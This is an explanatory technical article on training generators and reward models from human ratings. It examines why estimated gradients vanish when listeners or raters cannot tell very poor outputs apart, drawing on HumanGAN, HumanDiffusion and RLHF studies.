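# Learning from human ratings when the worst outputs cannot be rated: anchoring the gradient to real data

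## How does a model learn from people's ratings of its outputs?

In machine learning methods that use human feedback, people judge a model's outputs, and a training procedure adjusts the model based on their judgements. Developers use these methods when nobody can write a formula for a good output but most people can recognise one, as with a helpful answer or a natural voice. People can usually say which of two decent outputs is better, but they often can't when both are terrible, so a model that produces mostly terrible outputs gets little guidance.

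In one small example, a program makes one-second versions of the Japanese vowel /a/, and listeners on a crowdsourcing site rate each one on a slider from 0 (unnatural) to 1 (natural). *HumanDiffusion* (Ueda, Takamichi and colleagues, 2023) ran this test with 150 listeners. The sounds follow the design of *HumanGAN* (Fujii, Saito and colleagues, 2019), which started from recordings of 199 women. *HumanGAN* reduced the spectrum of each vowel from 513 numbers to the two that capture the most variation, then rescaled those two so that the recordings have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Pitch and the remaining features come from an average voice. Every sound the program can make is therefore a point on a plane, and we can ask how natural people find the sound at each point.

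### What people accept

The program is a generator, a neural network that turns random numbers into an output x, here a sound. New random numbers give a new sound. The women's recordings are the real data, meaning recorded or human-made examples that the developers trust to be good. Generators usually learn from real data alone. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as bringing the distribution of the model's outputs close to the unknown distribution that the examples came from. A generator that fully achieves this makes only sounds like those in the recordings.

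Listeners supply something different. Write D(x) for the acceptability of an output x, meaning how natural or acceptable people find it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Ueda and colleagues turn D(x) into a probability distribution by dividing it by its total over all possible outputs:

p_human(x) = D(x) / Z, where Z = ∫ D(x) dx

This is the human-acceptable distribution. Under it, a sound with acceptability 0.8 is twice as likely as one with 0.4, and a sound that nobody accepts never appears.

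The human-acceptable distribution can be wider than the real data, because people accept processed and synthetic voices that no speaker produced. Fujii and colleagues tested this by playing the sound at each point of a grid over the map to at least five listeners, 96 people in all, who rated it from 1 to 5. The region of natural-sounding vowels extended well beyond the region the recordings occupy. In *HumanACGAN*, Ueda, Fujii and colleagues (2021) got the same result with 105 listeners for the vowels /i/ and /e/, both when they asked whether a sound was natural and when they asked whether it sounded like the vowel in question. This evidence is direct, but it covers only two-dimensional maps of single vowels.

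Studies of whole sentences give less direct evidence. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played synthetic and real voices to British listeners and asked which were human. Listeners chose "human" in 41% of trials for synthetic voices that copied no particular speaker, 58% for clones of real speakers, and 62% for recordings of the real speakers. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners correctly identified a clone as artificial about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures show that synthetic speech can pass as human. They can't establish that the acceptable range is wider than the range of real voices, because a clone copies a real voice and may well sit inside that range.

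Lavan and colleagues also found that the same human recordings passed as human in 81% of trials when the other voices were the less convincing synthetic ones, but in only 62% when the others were clones. An acceptability value D(x) is therefore an average over particular listeners in a particular setting, not a fixed property of a sound.

### Gradients

To improve a generator, a training procedure needs a direction in which to move its outputs. The gradient of a quantity gives the direction in which it rises fastest and the rate at which it rises. Suppose an output is a single number x, and its acceptability is D(x) = exp(−x²/2), a hill with its top at zero. The gradient is then the slope of the hill. Its sign gives the uphill direction, and its size gives the steepness. On the two-dimensional vowel map, the gradient is an arrow pointing straight uphill.

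Many methods instead use the log-gradient, the gradient of the logarithm of D(x) or of a probability density. It equals the slope divided by the height, so it measures relative rather than absolute slope (Chen, 2026, *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*). For this hill, the log-gradient is −x.

| x | Height D(x) | Slope | Log-gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | −0.61 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.14 | −0.27 | −2 |
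| 4 | 0.0003 | −0.0013 | −4 |

Far from the top, the slope is nearly zero, but the log-gradient keeps growing because the height shrinks even faster than the slope. Someone with the formula for the hill can calculate the log-gradient as exactly −4, while someone with only ratings must divide one tiny measured number by another to estimate it.

The log-gradient can also be computed without finding Z, which would require adding up acceptability over every possible output. That sum is infeasible for anything as complicated as an image or a full recording. The logarithm of D(x)/Z is log D(x) minus log Z, and log Z is a constant, so its slope is zero. The log-gradient of the human-acceptable distribution therefore depends only on D(x) and its slope.

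A computer can easily calculate a neural network's slope, meaning how a small change in any input would alter the result, by working backwards through the network's known arithmetic operations. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator gets its slope this way from a second network that judges whether outputs look real. A computer can't do this with a listener, who only rates the sound just played. That rating doesn't show how the answer would have changed for a slightly different sound.

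### Estimating the gradient from answers

One can, however, play the slightly different sounds. HumanGAN, a GAN with people in place of the judging network, does this with paired perturbations. The procedure takes an output x, draws a small random shift Δ, and presents the listener with x + Δ and x − Δ. If the listener finds x + Δ more acceptable, then Δ points roughly uphill, and the bigger the difference, the steeper the climb. Averaging over n such shifts gives an estimate of the whole arrow:

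∇D(x) ≈ (1 / 2σ²n) · Σᵢ [D(x + Δᵢ) − D(x − Δᵢ)] · Δᵢ

Here ∇D(x) is the gradient and σ is the standard deviation of the random shifts. On the one-dimensional hill, shifting x = 1 by 0.5 each way gives acceptabilities of 0.32 and 0.88. Dividing their difference by the distance between the two points gives a slope of −0.56, close to the true −0.61.

The estimate then replaces the judging network's slope. The computer can already calculate how each of the generator's parameters changes x, and the listeners' answers indicate how x should change. Multiplying the two gives the change to make to the parameters.

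People can rank outputs instead of giving them numbers. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* (2023) presents an algorithm that needs only rankings of candidate outputs and has a theoretical guarantee ("zeroth-order" means that the method uses no derivatives). However, asking people at every step takes many questions. HumanGAN needs one comparison for each shift of each output in each training round, so 4 rounds with 100 outputs and 5 shifts per output require 2,000 comparisons, even though each output consists of just two numbers.

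### Drawing samples by Langevin steps

Following the gradient uphill has a flaw of its own. Every output ends up at the top of some hill, whereas the aim was to cover the whole acceptable range. Langevin sampling gets around this by adding noise. It starts from some output, takes a small step along the log-gradient, adds a small random jolt, and repeats:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (ε²/2) · ∇ log p(xₜ) + ε · ξₜ

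In this rule, p is the distribution to sample from, ε sets the step size, and ξₜ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. *Improved Techniques for Training Score-Based Generative Models* (2020) calls this procedure "noisy gradient ascent". The gradient moves outputs towards the likely regions, while the noise scatters them. Chen shows from the equations that once the outputs are distributed according to p, the two effects cancel exactly and the distribution stays the same.

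On the hill above, with ε = 0.1 and a start at x = 4, the first pull is only 0.02 while a typical jolt is 0.1, so any single step looks random. But the pull always points the same way, and after a thousand steps less than 1% of the original displacement remains.

*Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (2019) explains that exact samples require infinitely many, infinitely small steps, so in practice the samples are approximate. Chen cautions that showing that samples remain distributed as p once they reach it does not prove that they reach it from every starting point, which will matter when the starting point is bad. HumanDiffusion uses this procedure and gets the log-gradient from listeners' answers.

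### Fitting a reward model first

The more common approach today, and the standard one for language models, is to train a reward model, a network that learns from human judgements to predict how good an output is. The main model then learns from these predictions, so people need to judge fewer outputs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this approach to train simulated robots and game-playing programs, which need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could pay people to watch. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, asked which was better, and fitted the reward model to the answers. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

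The policy is the model that learns from the reward model, and it gives each possible output a probability. A language model is a policy in this sense because it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). The reward model is often a language model too. The usual way to build one is to take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer with one that produces a single number (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

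Turning comparisons into numbers requires an assumption about how preferences arise. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry rule. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two outputs, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

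Suppose that a rater perceives each output's reward plus some random error and picks the output with the larger total. Zeng and colleagues show that the rule follows exactly if the errors are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. Real raters also make slips even when one clip is far better, so Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance of an entirely random answer.

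Fitting the reward model means choosing parameters that make the raters' recorded answers as probable as possible. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons determine only differences in reward, so adding ten to every reward leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Unlike a slider from 0 to 1, a reward learned from comparisons has no fixed minimum, and a tie between two excellent outputs looks the same in the data as a tie between two useless ones.

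Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of outputs with high predicted reward. Without a constraint, this tends to fail because the policy can drift towards outputs for which the reward model's predictions are wrong. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for distance from a reference policy, typically the model from before this stage. The objective becomes the average reward minus τ · KL(π‖π_ref), where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and τ is the strength of the penalty.

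The KL divergence KL(p‖q) measures how far a distribution p is from a distribution q. It is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over samples x drawn from p. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and swapping p and q generally changes its value because the samples then come from q.

Zeng and colleagues give a formula for the best possible policy under this penalty. It multiplies the reference policy's probability for each output by exp(r(x)/τ), then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

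### When the answer carries no information

Both approaches depend on people's answers differing from one output to the next. If the output in the hill example is at x = 4 instead of x = 1, the two shifted sounds have acceptabilities of about 0.00004 and 0.002, and a listener would have to set two sliders about 0.002 apart for a correct estimate. The listener will more likely set both to zero, which makes the estimated slope zero. Ueda and colleagues note in the HumanDiffusion paper that it is difficult to judge the naturalness of two extremely poor sounds. If the estimated log-gradient is also zero, the thousand Langevin steps that would have moved the output back up the hill become a random walk, which typically ends about three units from where it began, in either direction.

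A reward model can learn only from the ratings it is given. Christiano and colleagues let raters declare two clips incomparable and left those pairs out of the data, as did Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. The reward model therefore learns nothing from these pairs, even though the clips may both be bad. If the rewards are equal across everything the policy is likely to produce, multiplying by exp(r(x)/τ) doesn't change their relative probabilities, and the best policy is the reference.

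A training procedure still has to move the model somewhere. What should it go by when the person's answer carries no information?

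## What goes wrong when people rate extremely poor outputs?

Suppose a listener hears two terrible versions of the vowel /a/ and sets both sliders to zero. The listener may have noticed that one was slightly better but had no room left on the slider to show it. They may have been unable to tell which was better. Or the sounds may have been so far from speech, like two bursts of static, that it made no sense to ask which was the more natural /a/.

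All three problems leave the same two zeros in the data. The floor region consists of outputs so poor that their ratings sit at the bottom of the scale and hardly differ from one another. The remedy depends on the cause. A better scale or more listeners can help if the scale is too short, but not if people can't hear the difference. If the question makes no sense, the raters need a different question.

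### The scale runs out of room

If the average rating of a sound is the lowest value on the scale, everyone must have given it that rating. On a scale from 0 to 1, for example, an average of 0 means nobody rated the sound above 0, because no rating below 0 could offset a higher one. The ratings therefore have zero variance. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (Pieper and Voran, 2026) uses this fact to work out how closely an automatic quality measure can match human ratings.

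Ratings of a sound also can't vary much when their average, z, is near 0 or 1. Each rating is between 0 and 1, so its square is no larger than the rating itself, and the average of the squared ratings is at most z. The variance is that average minus z², so it is at most z(1 − z). It reaches this limit only if every rating is either 0 or 1.

People usually disagree less than that. According to the SOS hypothesis (short for "standard deviation of opinion scores"), the variance in a given experiment is a fixed fraction a of the limit, whatever the item. Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definition of QoE Metrics*, state the hypothesis for any bounded scale. On a scale from 0 to 1 it becomes

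standard deviation = √(a · z(1 − z))

Rescaling the ratings afterwards does not change the fraction a, so researchers can use it to compare experiments that used different scales. Pieper and Voran cite earlier work in which the median value of a was 0.24 across 28 sets of ratings from many kinds of test, and 0.15 across six sets of image ratings. The table below uses a = 0.2. Its last column gives the number of listeners per sound needed to tell a sound from one half as good, meaning that the gap between their average ratings is twice the gap's standard error.

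| Average rating z | Standard deviation | Listeners needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 44 |
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 236 |
| 0.002 | 0.02 | about 2,400 |

Ranking the sound at 0.02 takes about 40 times as many listeners as ranking the one at 0.5, even though listeners agree much more closely about it. This is because, near the bottom of the scale, the gap between the two sounds being compared shrinks in proportion to z, while the disagreement among listeners shrinks only with the square root of z.

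The same thing happens on the common five-point scale, where 1 means "bad" and 2 means "poor". If 22 of 24 listeners vote "bad" and two vote "poor", the average is 1.08, which corresponds to about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. A sound with half that score gets one "poor" vote instead of two. Nearly all the listeners rate both sounds "bad", but a single vote determines which one ranks higher.

Reliability figures for a whole test can hide this. Pieper and Voran show that if votes are right on average, the correlation between average ratings and true quality is

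√( Var(Y) / (Var(Y) + v/n) )

where Y is the true quality, v is the average variance of a single item's votes, and n is the number of votes per item. With a = 0.2 and five votes per item, the correlation is 0.96 when the items cover the whole scale evenly. When they all lie between 0 and 0.04, it is 0.38. No automatic measure can be expected to do better than that, because even one that knew the true quality of every item would be compared with noisy averages.

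The formula is also least trustworthy at the bottom of the scale. *Systematic Analysis of Experiment Precision Measures and Methods for Experiments Comparison* (Nawała, Hoßfeld and colleagues, 2022) estimates the parameter a by least squares, which gives far more weight to items with middling ratings. On a five-point scale, an item at the centre counts about 150 times as much as one averaging 1.08. For that poor item, a = 0.2 is impossible, because votes averaging 1.08 must include some 2s, which alone produce slightly more variance than the formula allows. The table is therefore an extrapolation, though the limit z(1 − z) holds regardless.

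Pieper and Voran compared votes from 18 tests, 14 of speech and two each of images and video, with a simple model in which votes follow a binomial distribution. In 17 of the tests, people disagreed less than the model predicted. Pieper and Voran suggest that people save the ends of the scale for extreme items, whereas the model predicts some "bad" and "excellent" votes for middling items too. If so, a "bad" vote is good evidence that an item is near the bottom, but it doesn't show how near.

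More ratings help only if they are right on average. If every listener rates both sounds exactly zero, 2,400 listeners give the same answer as six. This can happen because the slider doesn't go low enough or because nobody hears a difference.

### Can people tell which of two bad items is better?

Ueda and colleagues assume that listeners can't judge the difference between two extremely poor sounds. They base this on intuition and on preliminary experiments in which the estimated log-gradients for such sounds were close to zero and the sampling didn't converge. They didn't measure how reliable the listeners were, for instance by playing the same pair to several people and checking whether they agreed. Listeners who heard the difference clearly but reached the end of the slider would also produce near-zero estimates.

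HumanDiffusion's rating format makes that second explanation more likely than it was for HumanGAN. HumanGAN's listeners rated the difference between two sounds, from −1 to 1, so a listener who heard that one awful sound was better than another could report it. HumanDiffusion's listeners rate each sound separately, from 0 to 1, because the method needs the acceptability D(x) as well as its slope. Ueda and colleagues write that people are better at relative than at absolute evaluation. But they also think that HumanGAN's listeners couldn't distinguish sounds far from the acceptable range. If so, the problem is hearing rather than the rating format, but no measurement supports this explanation either.

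The speech and video tests above record how much people's votes vary. They can't show whether the votes rank the bad clips correctly, because there is no independent ranking to check them against.

A study of legal work comes closer, because its designers chose the quality levels in advance. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 legal tasks under instructions to produce "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work. Practising lawyers then compared the answers in pairs. With the lawyers' choices pooled for each task, "good" beat "intermediate" in 93% of tasks and "excellent" beat "good" in 83%, so the lawyers ordered the lower pair at least as well as the upper one.

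This counts against the idea that judgement gets steadily worse as quality falls. But we can't infer much from it about the floor region, because an intermediate answer from a strong language model is still a readable legal document. People might judge equally well across a wide range of quality and then fail abruptly once an output stops making sense.

There is also evidence of people doing badly, though it's hard to say why. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, asked five students with no background in robotics to compare clips of a simulated robot learning to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with a reward formula experts had written for the task, compared with the roughly 50% expected from guessing. A robot that is still learning to flip produces plenty of bad clips, which may have confused the students. But the 40% figure covers all the clips, not just the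 bad ones, and the students may have had a different idea of a good backflip from the experts.

I would separate three possibilities: raters may see no difference, see one but disagree about what counts as better, or see it clearly but be unable to express it. Showing raters the same pair more than once would help to distinguish these cases. Someone who sees no difference should often change their answer, while someone who applies an unusual standard should give the same one.

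### When the question no longer applies

Averaging ratings makes sense only if there is a true value to estimate. Pieper and Voran take it as an axiom that each clip has a true quality and that the average vote approaches it as the number of voters grows. That's reasonable for a phone call with some crackle, but it's much less clear that a burst of static has a true naturalness as the vowel /a/. If it doesn't, averaging a thousand people's ratings would only show how people use a slider when the question doesn't apply.

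Ueda and colleagues give sounds that don't resemble speech as their example of extremely poor quality. Their slider ran from unnatural to natural, so a zero could mean either very unnatural speech or something that wasn't speech. A preliminary question, such as whether the listener hears a voice, would separate the two. Without one, nobody can tell from the ratings how often the naturalness question didn't apply.

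### Letting raters decline to compare

Some robotics researchers let people refuse to answer, as Christiano and colleagues did with incomparable clips. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) includes such refusals in a benchmark for methods that learn from preferences. Its simulated teachers are programs that use the true reward and fixed rules to choose their answers.

The skipping teacher adds up the true reward in each of two clips and picks the clip with the higher total, but it discards the pair if both totals are below a threshold. A pair with one bad clip and one good clip therefore stays in the data, and the reward model can still learn that the bad clip is bad. However, the reward model loses any ordering among the bad clips.

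The teacher skips a pair only if both clips earn less than a threshold, which is 10% of what the current policy earns on average over a clip of the same length. If the policy earns 600 points in 1,000 steps, a 50-step clip earns 30 points on average, so the threshold is 3. The threshold drops if the policy gets worse. If a policy produced only equally bad clips, the teacher would skip none of the pairs, but a person might decline them all.

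Lee and colleagues found that skipping led to better results than answering every question perfectly on hard tasks, such as teaching a simulated four-legged robot to walk. Cheng and colleagues later ran the same kind of comparison with three learning algorithms: PEBBLE, MRN and their own, RIME. Each cell below gives the average result with perfect answers, then with skipping.

| Task | PEBBLE | MRN | RIME |
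|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking (points) | 877 → 904 | 914 → 920 | 959 → 951 |
| Four-legged walking (points) | 620 → 776 | 683 → 653 | 678 → 756 |
| Hammering (success rate) | 37% → 55% | 67% → 52% | 56% → 55% |

Skipping helped PEBBLE on all three tasks but hurt MRN on two of them. These are averages of only five runs, and the runs varied a lot. With perfect answers, PEBBLE's standard deviation was 194 points on four-legged walking and 45 percentage points on hammering. The results don't show that skipping consistently helps or hurts.

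These experiments also test only part of what a skip button does. The simulated teacher always knows which bad clip is better, so each skip throws away a correct answer. Losing those answers appears to do little harm, but the experiments don't measure the benefit of sparing a confused person from guessing, which is the main reason to offer a skip button. Lee and colleagues also first trained every policy to explore varied behaviour, because a robot moving at random gives a teacher little to compare. This removed some of the worst clips before the teacher was asked to compare any.

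### Asking a different question

If the scale is too short, developers can ask a question that still distinguishes between bad outputs. Hoßfeld and colleagues reproduce figures from the E-model, a formula that engineers use to plan telephone networks. It converts the average rating of a call into the percentage of people who would rate it good or better, rate it poor or worse, or give up on the call.

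| Average rating (1 to 5) | Good or better | Poor or worse | Would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.04% | 99% | 97% |
| 1.5 | 2% | 87% | 71% |
| 2.0 | 9% | 65% | 43% |

Between ratings of 1.0 and 1.5, the share of people answering "good or better" rises by only 2 percentage points, while the share who give up on the call falls by 26. Asking whether a call is bad enough to abandon therefore distinguishes between terrible calls much better than asking whether it is good. The data behind the formula come mostly from the 1970s and 1980s, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers. For synthetic vowels, the equivalent might be to ask whether the listener can hear a voice.

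Unlike an ordinary tie, a "both bad" button lets raters mark two outputs as below some level of quality. A reward model trained on these answers can learn where the floor region begins, but not which changes would move an output towards leaving it, because every pair inside the region gets the same answer. If developers discard these pairs, as the B-Pref teacher does, they also lose the information about the boundary. The button needs to be separate from "can't compare", which a rater might choose for two good outputs with different strengths.

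Another option is to compare each output with a fixed reference, but a good recording is a poor reference for very bad outputs. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, an output whose reward is 6 below the reference wins 0.25% of comparisons, and one that is 7 below wins 0.09%. After a hundred comparisons each, both have most likely lost every time. With a reference halfway between the two outputs, they would win 62% and 38% of the time, a difference that is easy to detect. Developers would need a series of poor references, perhaps made by damaging a good recording by known amounts. Raters could then express differences between very poor outputs, provided they can perceive them.

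Developers could also replace an overall rating with a rubric, a list of specific criteria that each earn or lose points. Yang and colleagues tested rubrics against direct comparisons, with 51 lawyers and about 1,500 judgements of each kind. In a single comparison, lawyers picked the answer intended to be better 66.9% of the time, while rubric totals ranked it higher 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Comparisons were also quicker, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for rubrics.

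Pooling the judgements widened the difference. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for rubrics. Many modestly accurate comparisons can produce an accurate ranking if their errors are independent, but more scoring can't fix a rubric whose criteria don't distinguish between the answers. Yang and colleagues found that answers of different quality tied on individual criteria about three-quarters of the time. A criterion that both outputs fail gives no information about which is better, just like two zeros on a slider. To order terrible outputs, a rubric would need criteria easy enough for some of them to pass.

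Length may have influenced the comparisons. In 99.3% of the original pairs, the answer intended to be better was also longer. Yang and colleagues then generated new versions of the weaker answers that were longer than the excellent ones, and asked lawyers to judge 300 of these pairs. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70% to 44%. Some of this drop may reflect real quality, since a thorough legal answer takes space and rewriting an answer can improve it. But if people rely on length when both answers are competent, they may rely on it more when both are useless and they still have to pick one. Their choices would then agree with one another, and a model trained on them could learn to make its useless outputs longer.

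## Why does the gradient vanish far from acceptable outputs?

When ratings hardly differ, any gradient estimated from them is close to zero. HumanGAN is a clear example because its only training signal is listeners' comparisons.

### From a listener's answer to a change in the generator

HumanGAN's objective is the total acceptability of a batch of outputs:

V = Σₙ D(G(zₙ))

Here G is the generator and zₙ is the set of random numbers it turns into the nth output, xₙ = G(zₙ). Unlike an ordinary GAN's objective, HumanGAN's contains no real recordings, so the generator can learn where the good vowels are only from the listeners' answers.

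Training raises V by repeatedly changing the generator's parameters θ:

θ ← θ + α · Σₙ ∇D(xₙ) · ∂xₙ/∂θ

The learning rate α sets the size of the change in θ. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to θ is the product of ∇D(xₙ) and ∂xₙ/∂θ. The computer calculates ∂xₙ/∂θ exactly, but listeners estimate ∇D(xₙ), and if their estimate is zero, the product is zero too.

Fujii and colleagues asked listeners to compare the two shifted versions of each sound on a five-point scale, and scored the answers 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1, where 1 means that x + Δ is much more natural and 0 means that the two are equally natural. Suppose the shift is Δ = (0.8, −0.3) on the vowel map and the listener finds x + Δ somewhat better. Multiplying the shift by the score of 0.5 gives (0.4, −0.15), an arrow pointing towards the better sound. The procedure averages such arrows over several shifts and rescales the result.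 An answer of "equal" contributes an arrow of length zero, so if every listener gives that answer for every output in the batch, the generator does not change.

The method belongs to a family that *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) introduced for "black-box" problems, in which one can evaluate a candidate but knows nothing else about the function.

With R shifts per output, Fujii and colleagues multiply the sum by 1/(2σR), while Ueda and colleagues use 1/(2σ²R) in the HumanACGAN paper. In one dimension, the difference between the two ratings is roughly 2Δ times the slope. Multiplying by Δ gives 2Δ² times the slope, and Δ² averages σ², so dividing by 2σ² recovers the slope. *Guided evolutionary strategies* (Maheswaranathan, Metz and colleagues, 2018) also uses this standard form. The factor 1/(2σR) would be right if the last term in the sum were a draw with a standard deviation of one,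 before it was multiplied by σ to make the shift. That may be where HumanGAN's version came from. The two factors are equal at σ = 1, the value Fujii and colleagues used. At other values, 1/(2σR) gives a gradient estimate with the right direction but the wrong length, which a different learning rate would correct.

### A hill with a long flat foot

The acceptability curve in this example is D(x) = exp(−x²/8), where x is measured in standard deviations of the real recordings. The curve has twice the spread of the recordings, consistent with the finding that people accept a wider range of vowels than speakers produce. The last column compares a sound one unit closer to the peak with a sound one unit further away.

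| x | D(x) | Slope of D | Log-gradient | Difference in acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | −0.22 | −0.25 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.044 | −0.055 | −1.25 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.000004 | −0.000009 | −2.5 | 0.00004 |

When people rate single sounds on a five-point scale, neighbouring answers are 0.25 apart in acceptability. HumanGAN's comparison scale has coarser steps of 0.5. A listener who perceives the difference perfectly and picks the nearest answer would choose 0.5 at x = 1 and "equal" at both x = 5 and x = 10.

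Inconsistency among listeners can recover some of the gradient. If the answers at x = 5 vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, more of them will favour the better sound than the worse one, and about 65 comparisons would make the average difference twice its standard error. At x = 10, this would take about 630 million comparisons, whereas HumanGAN collects five per output in each round.

Perfect measurement wouldn't solve the problem either. If an output moved along the slope of D by a distance equal to the slope at each step, it would take about 25 steps to get from x = 5 to x = 1, but about 47,000 to get from x = 10 to x = 5. With steps equal to the log-gradient, an output starting at x = 10 would pass x = 5 in three steps, moving to 7.5, then 5.6, then 4.2. Langevin sampling needs the log-gradient, which is largest where the ratings are least informative.

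Estimating the log-gradient at x = 10 means dividing the slope of the average rating, about −0.000009, by the average rating itself, about 0.000004. If a few careless clicks raise the average rating there to 0.01 without changing the slope, the estimate shrinks in magnitude from −2.5 to −0.0009.

Ratings of zero also fit many curves. If acceptability were exp(−|x|) instead, it would be 0.00005 at x = 10. No listener could distinguish that from 0.000004, yet the log-gradient would be −1 instead of −2.5. Any method that moves outputs through the floor region has to get its direction and step size from an assumption. HumanDiffusion builds in its assumption by adding a pull towards real recordings.

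Ordinary GANs also suffer from vanishing gradients, but there the cause is a judging network that has become too accurate. Once it classifies every generated output as fake with near-certainty, small changes to an output no longer affect the classification. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) reports an experiment in which the generator's gradient shrank by five orders of magnitude in the best case, after 4,000 training steps for the judging network. Developers can respond by training that network less, but HumanGAN's developers cannot adjust their listeners' hearing.

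### How far apart should the two sounds be?

Increasing σ makes the sounds differ more, which helps only up to a point. Fujii and colleagues found that with a very small σ, listeners can't hear a difference and the gradient vanishes, while with a very large σ, the gradient becomes inaccurate. They tried several values in preliminary experiments and chose 1.

Small shifts make the slope hard to estimate even on the steep part of the hill. At x = 1, sounds 0.1 to either side differ in acceptability by only 0.04. The procedure must also divide by a small number, which magnifies listeners' errors. The true slope is 0.22. If answers have a standard deviation of 0.5 and there are five per output, the error in the estimated slope is about 0.11 when σ = 1 but 1.1 when σ = 0.1.

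Large shifts cause a different error. Maheswaranathan and colleagues explain that using shifts in equal and opposite pairs cancels the effect of the hill's curvature, but higher-order terms remain and matter more as σ grows. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) treats the estimate as the gradient of a smoothed function, whose value at each point is an average over the surrounding points. For the example hill, one can calculate the estimate that perfect ratings and an unlimited number of shifts would give.

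| Size of shifts | Estimated slope at x = 1 | Estimated slope at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| True slope | −0.22 | −0.000009 |
| σ = 1 | −0.16 | −0.00008 |
| σ = 2 | −0.083 | −0.0017 |
| σ = 5 | −0.013 | −0.023 |

Wide shifts flatten the hill near its top but extend its slope to distant outputs. At x = 10 with σ = 5, about one shift in six moves one of the two sounds to where acceptability is at least 0.25, and a listener can easily tell that sound from the other. With σ = 1, this happens about once in 40 billion shifts. A developer might therefore start with wide shifts and narrow them as the outputs improve.

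That works less well as outputs get more complicated, because a random shift must land on the hill in every dimension at once. Suppose the hill is round and ten-dimensional, and the output is wrong in only one dimension. With σ = 5, the estimated slope at x = 10 shrinks from −0.023 with one dimension to −0.000003 with ten, because the shifts that correct the bad dimension usually ruin some of the other nine. Even the vowel spectrum had 513 dimensions before Fujii and colleagues reduced it to two.

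More raters allow smaller shifts, but the number needed rises steeply. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, analyse a method that shifts a policy's parameters and has people compare the resulting behaviour. When human inconsistency is the main source of error, the shift size in their theorem falls with the fourth root of the number of people judging each pair, so halving the shift takes sixteen times as many people.

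Wang, Wang and Johansson (2025), in *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons*, derive a bound that contains both kinds of error. Their algorithm compares the current point with one a distance δ away and learns only which did better. After a long run with small steps, the average size of the gradient is, up to a constant, at most

Lδ + s + 4v/δ

where L limits how sharply the function can curve, s measures the noise in its slope, and v measures the noise in its value. Large shifts increase Lδ, and small ones increase 4v/δ. The sum is smallest when δ = 2√(v/L), so four times as much noise in the value calls for a shift twice as large.

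Such theorems don't guarantee that training reaches an acceptable output. Both papers prove that the method tends towards a point where the gradient is small. That point is usually the top of a hill, or the bottom of a valley when minimising, but the gradient is also small on the flat ground far from the hill. An output at x = 10, where the slope is 0.000009, nearly satisfies the condition before training starts.

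When raters cannot tell two bad outputs apart, what happens next depends on the answers they are allowed to give. HumanGAN's listeners can answer "equal", and the output then stops changing. Wang and colleagues' algorithm forces a choice and always takes a step of the same length, so if the choices are guesses, the output moves in random directions.

### Letting people search for themselves

A person could explore a whole range of sounds instead of comparing two nearby ones. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues, 2020) gave participants a slider that changes one dimension of an item, such as the hue of a colour, and asked them to move it to the best setting. In the next trial, the slider changes another dimension. Under certain assumptions about people's errors, the resulting settings are samples from a distribution that favours better items, much like those Langevin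 sampling would produce.

Harrison and colleagues compared this with a method in which people repeatedly choose between the current item and a random variation on it. In a test with 422 participants and eight words, such as "lavender" and "sunset", new raters judged that the sliders' colours matched the words better. The slider method also improved faster and produced fewer poor matches. Changing the size of the random variations didn't make the choice method perform as well.

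A slider can cross the floor region in one movement if its path includes a good output. On the one-dimensional hill, a listener starting at x = 10 could drag the slider to zero. But if the hill is round and two-dimensional, and the output is at 10 in both dimensions, moving only one slider can raise the acceptability to at most 0.000004. Every position on that slider sounds equally bad until someone fixes the other dimension. Colours don't have this problem because they have only three dimensions and no colour is as bad to look at as static is to hear.

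### Starting the generator in the right place

Fujii and colleagues kept the generator out of the floor region. Their generator had only two hidden layers of four units each. They drew its starting parameters at random, checked where its outputs fell on the listeners' acceptability map, and redrew the parameters until the outputs covered regions of higher acceptability. They then ran the four rounds of training.

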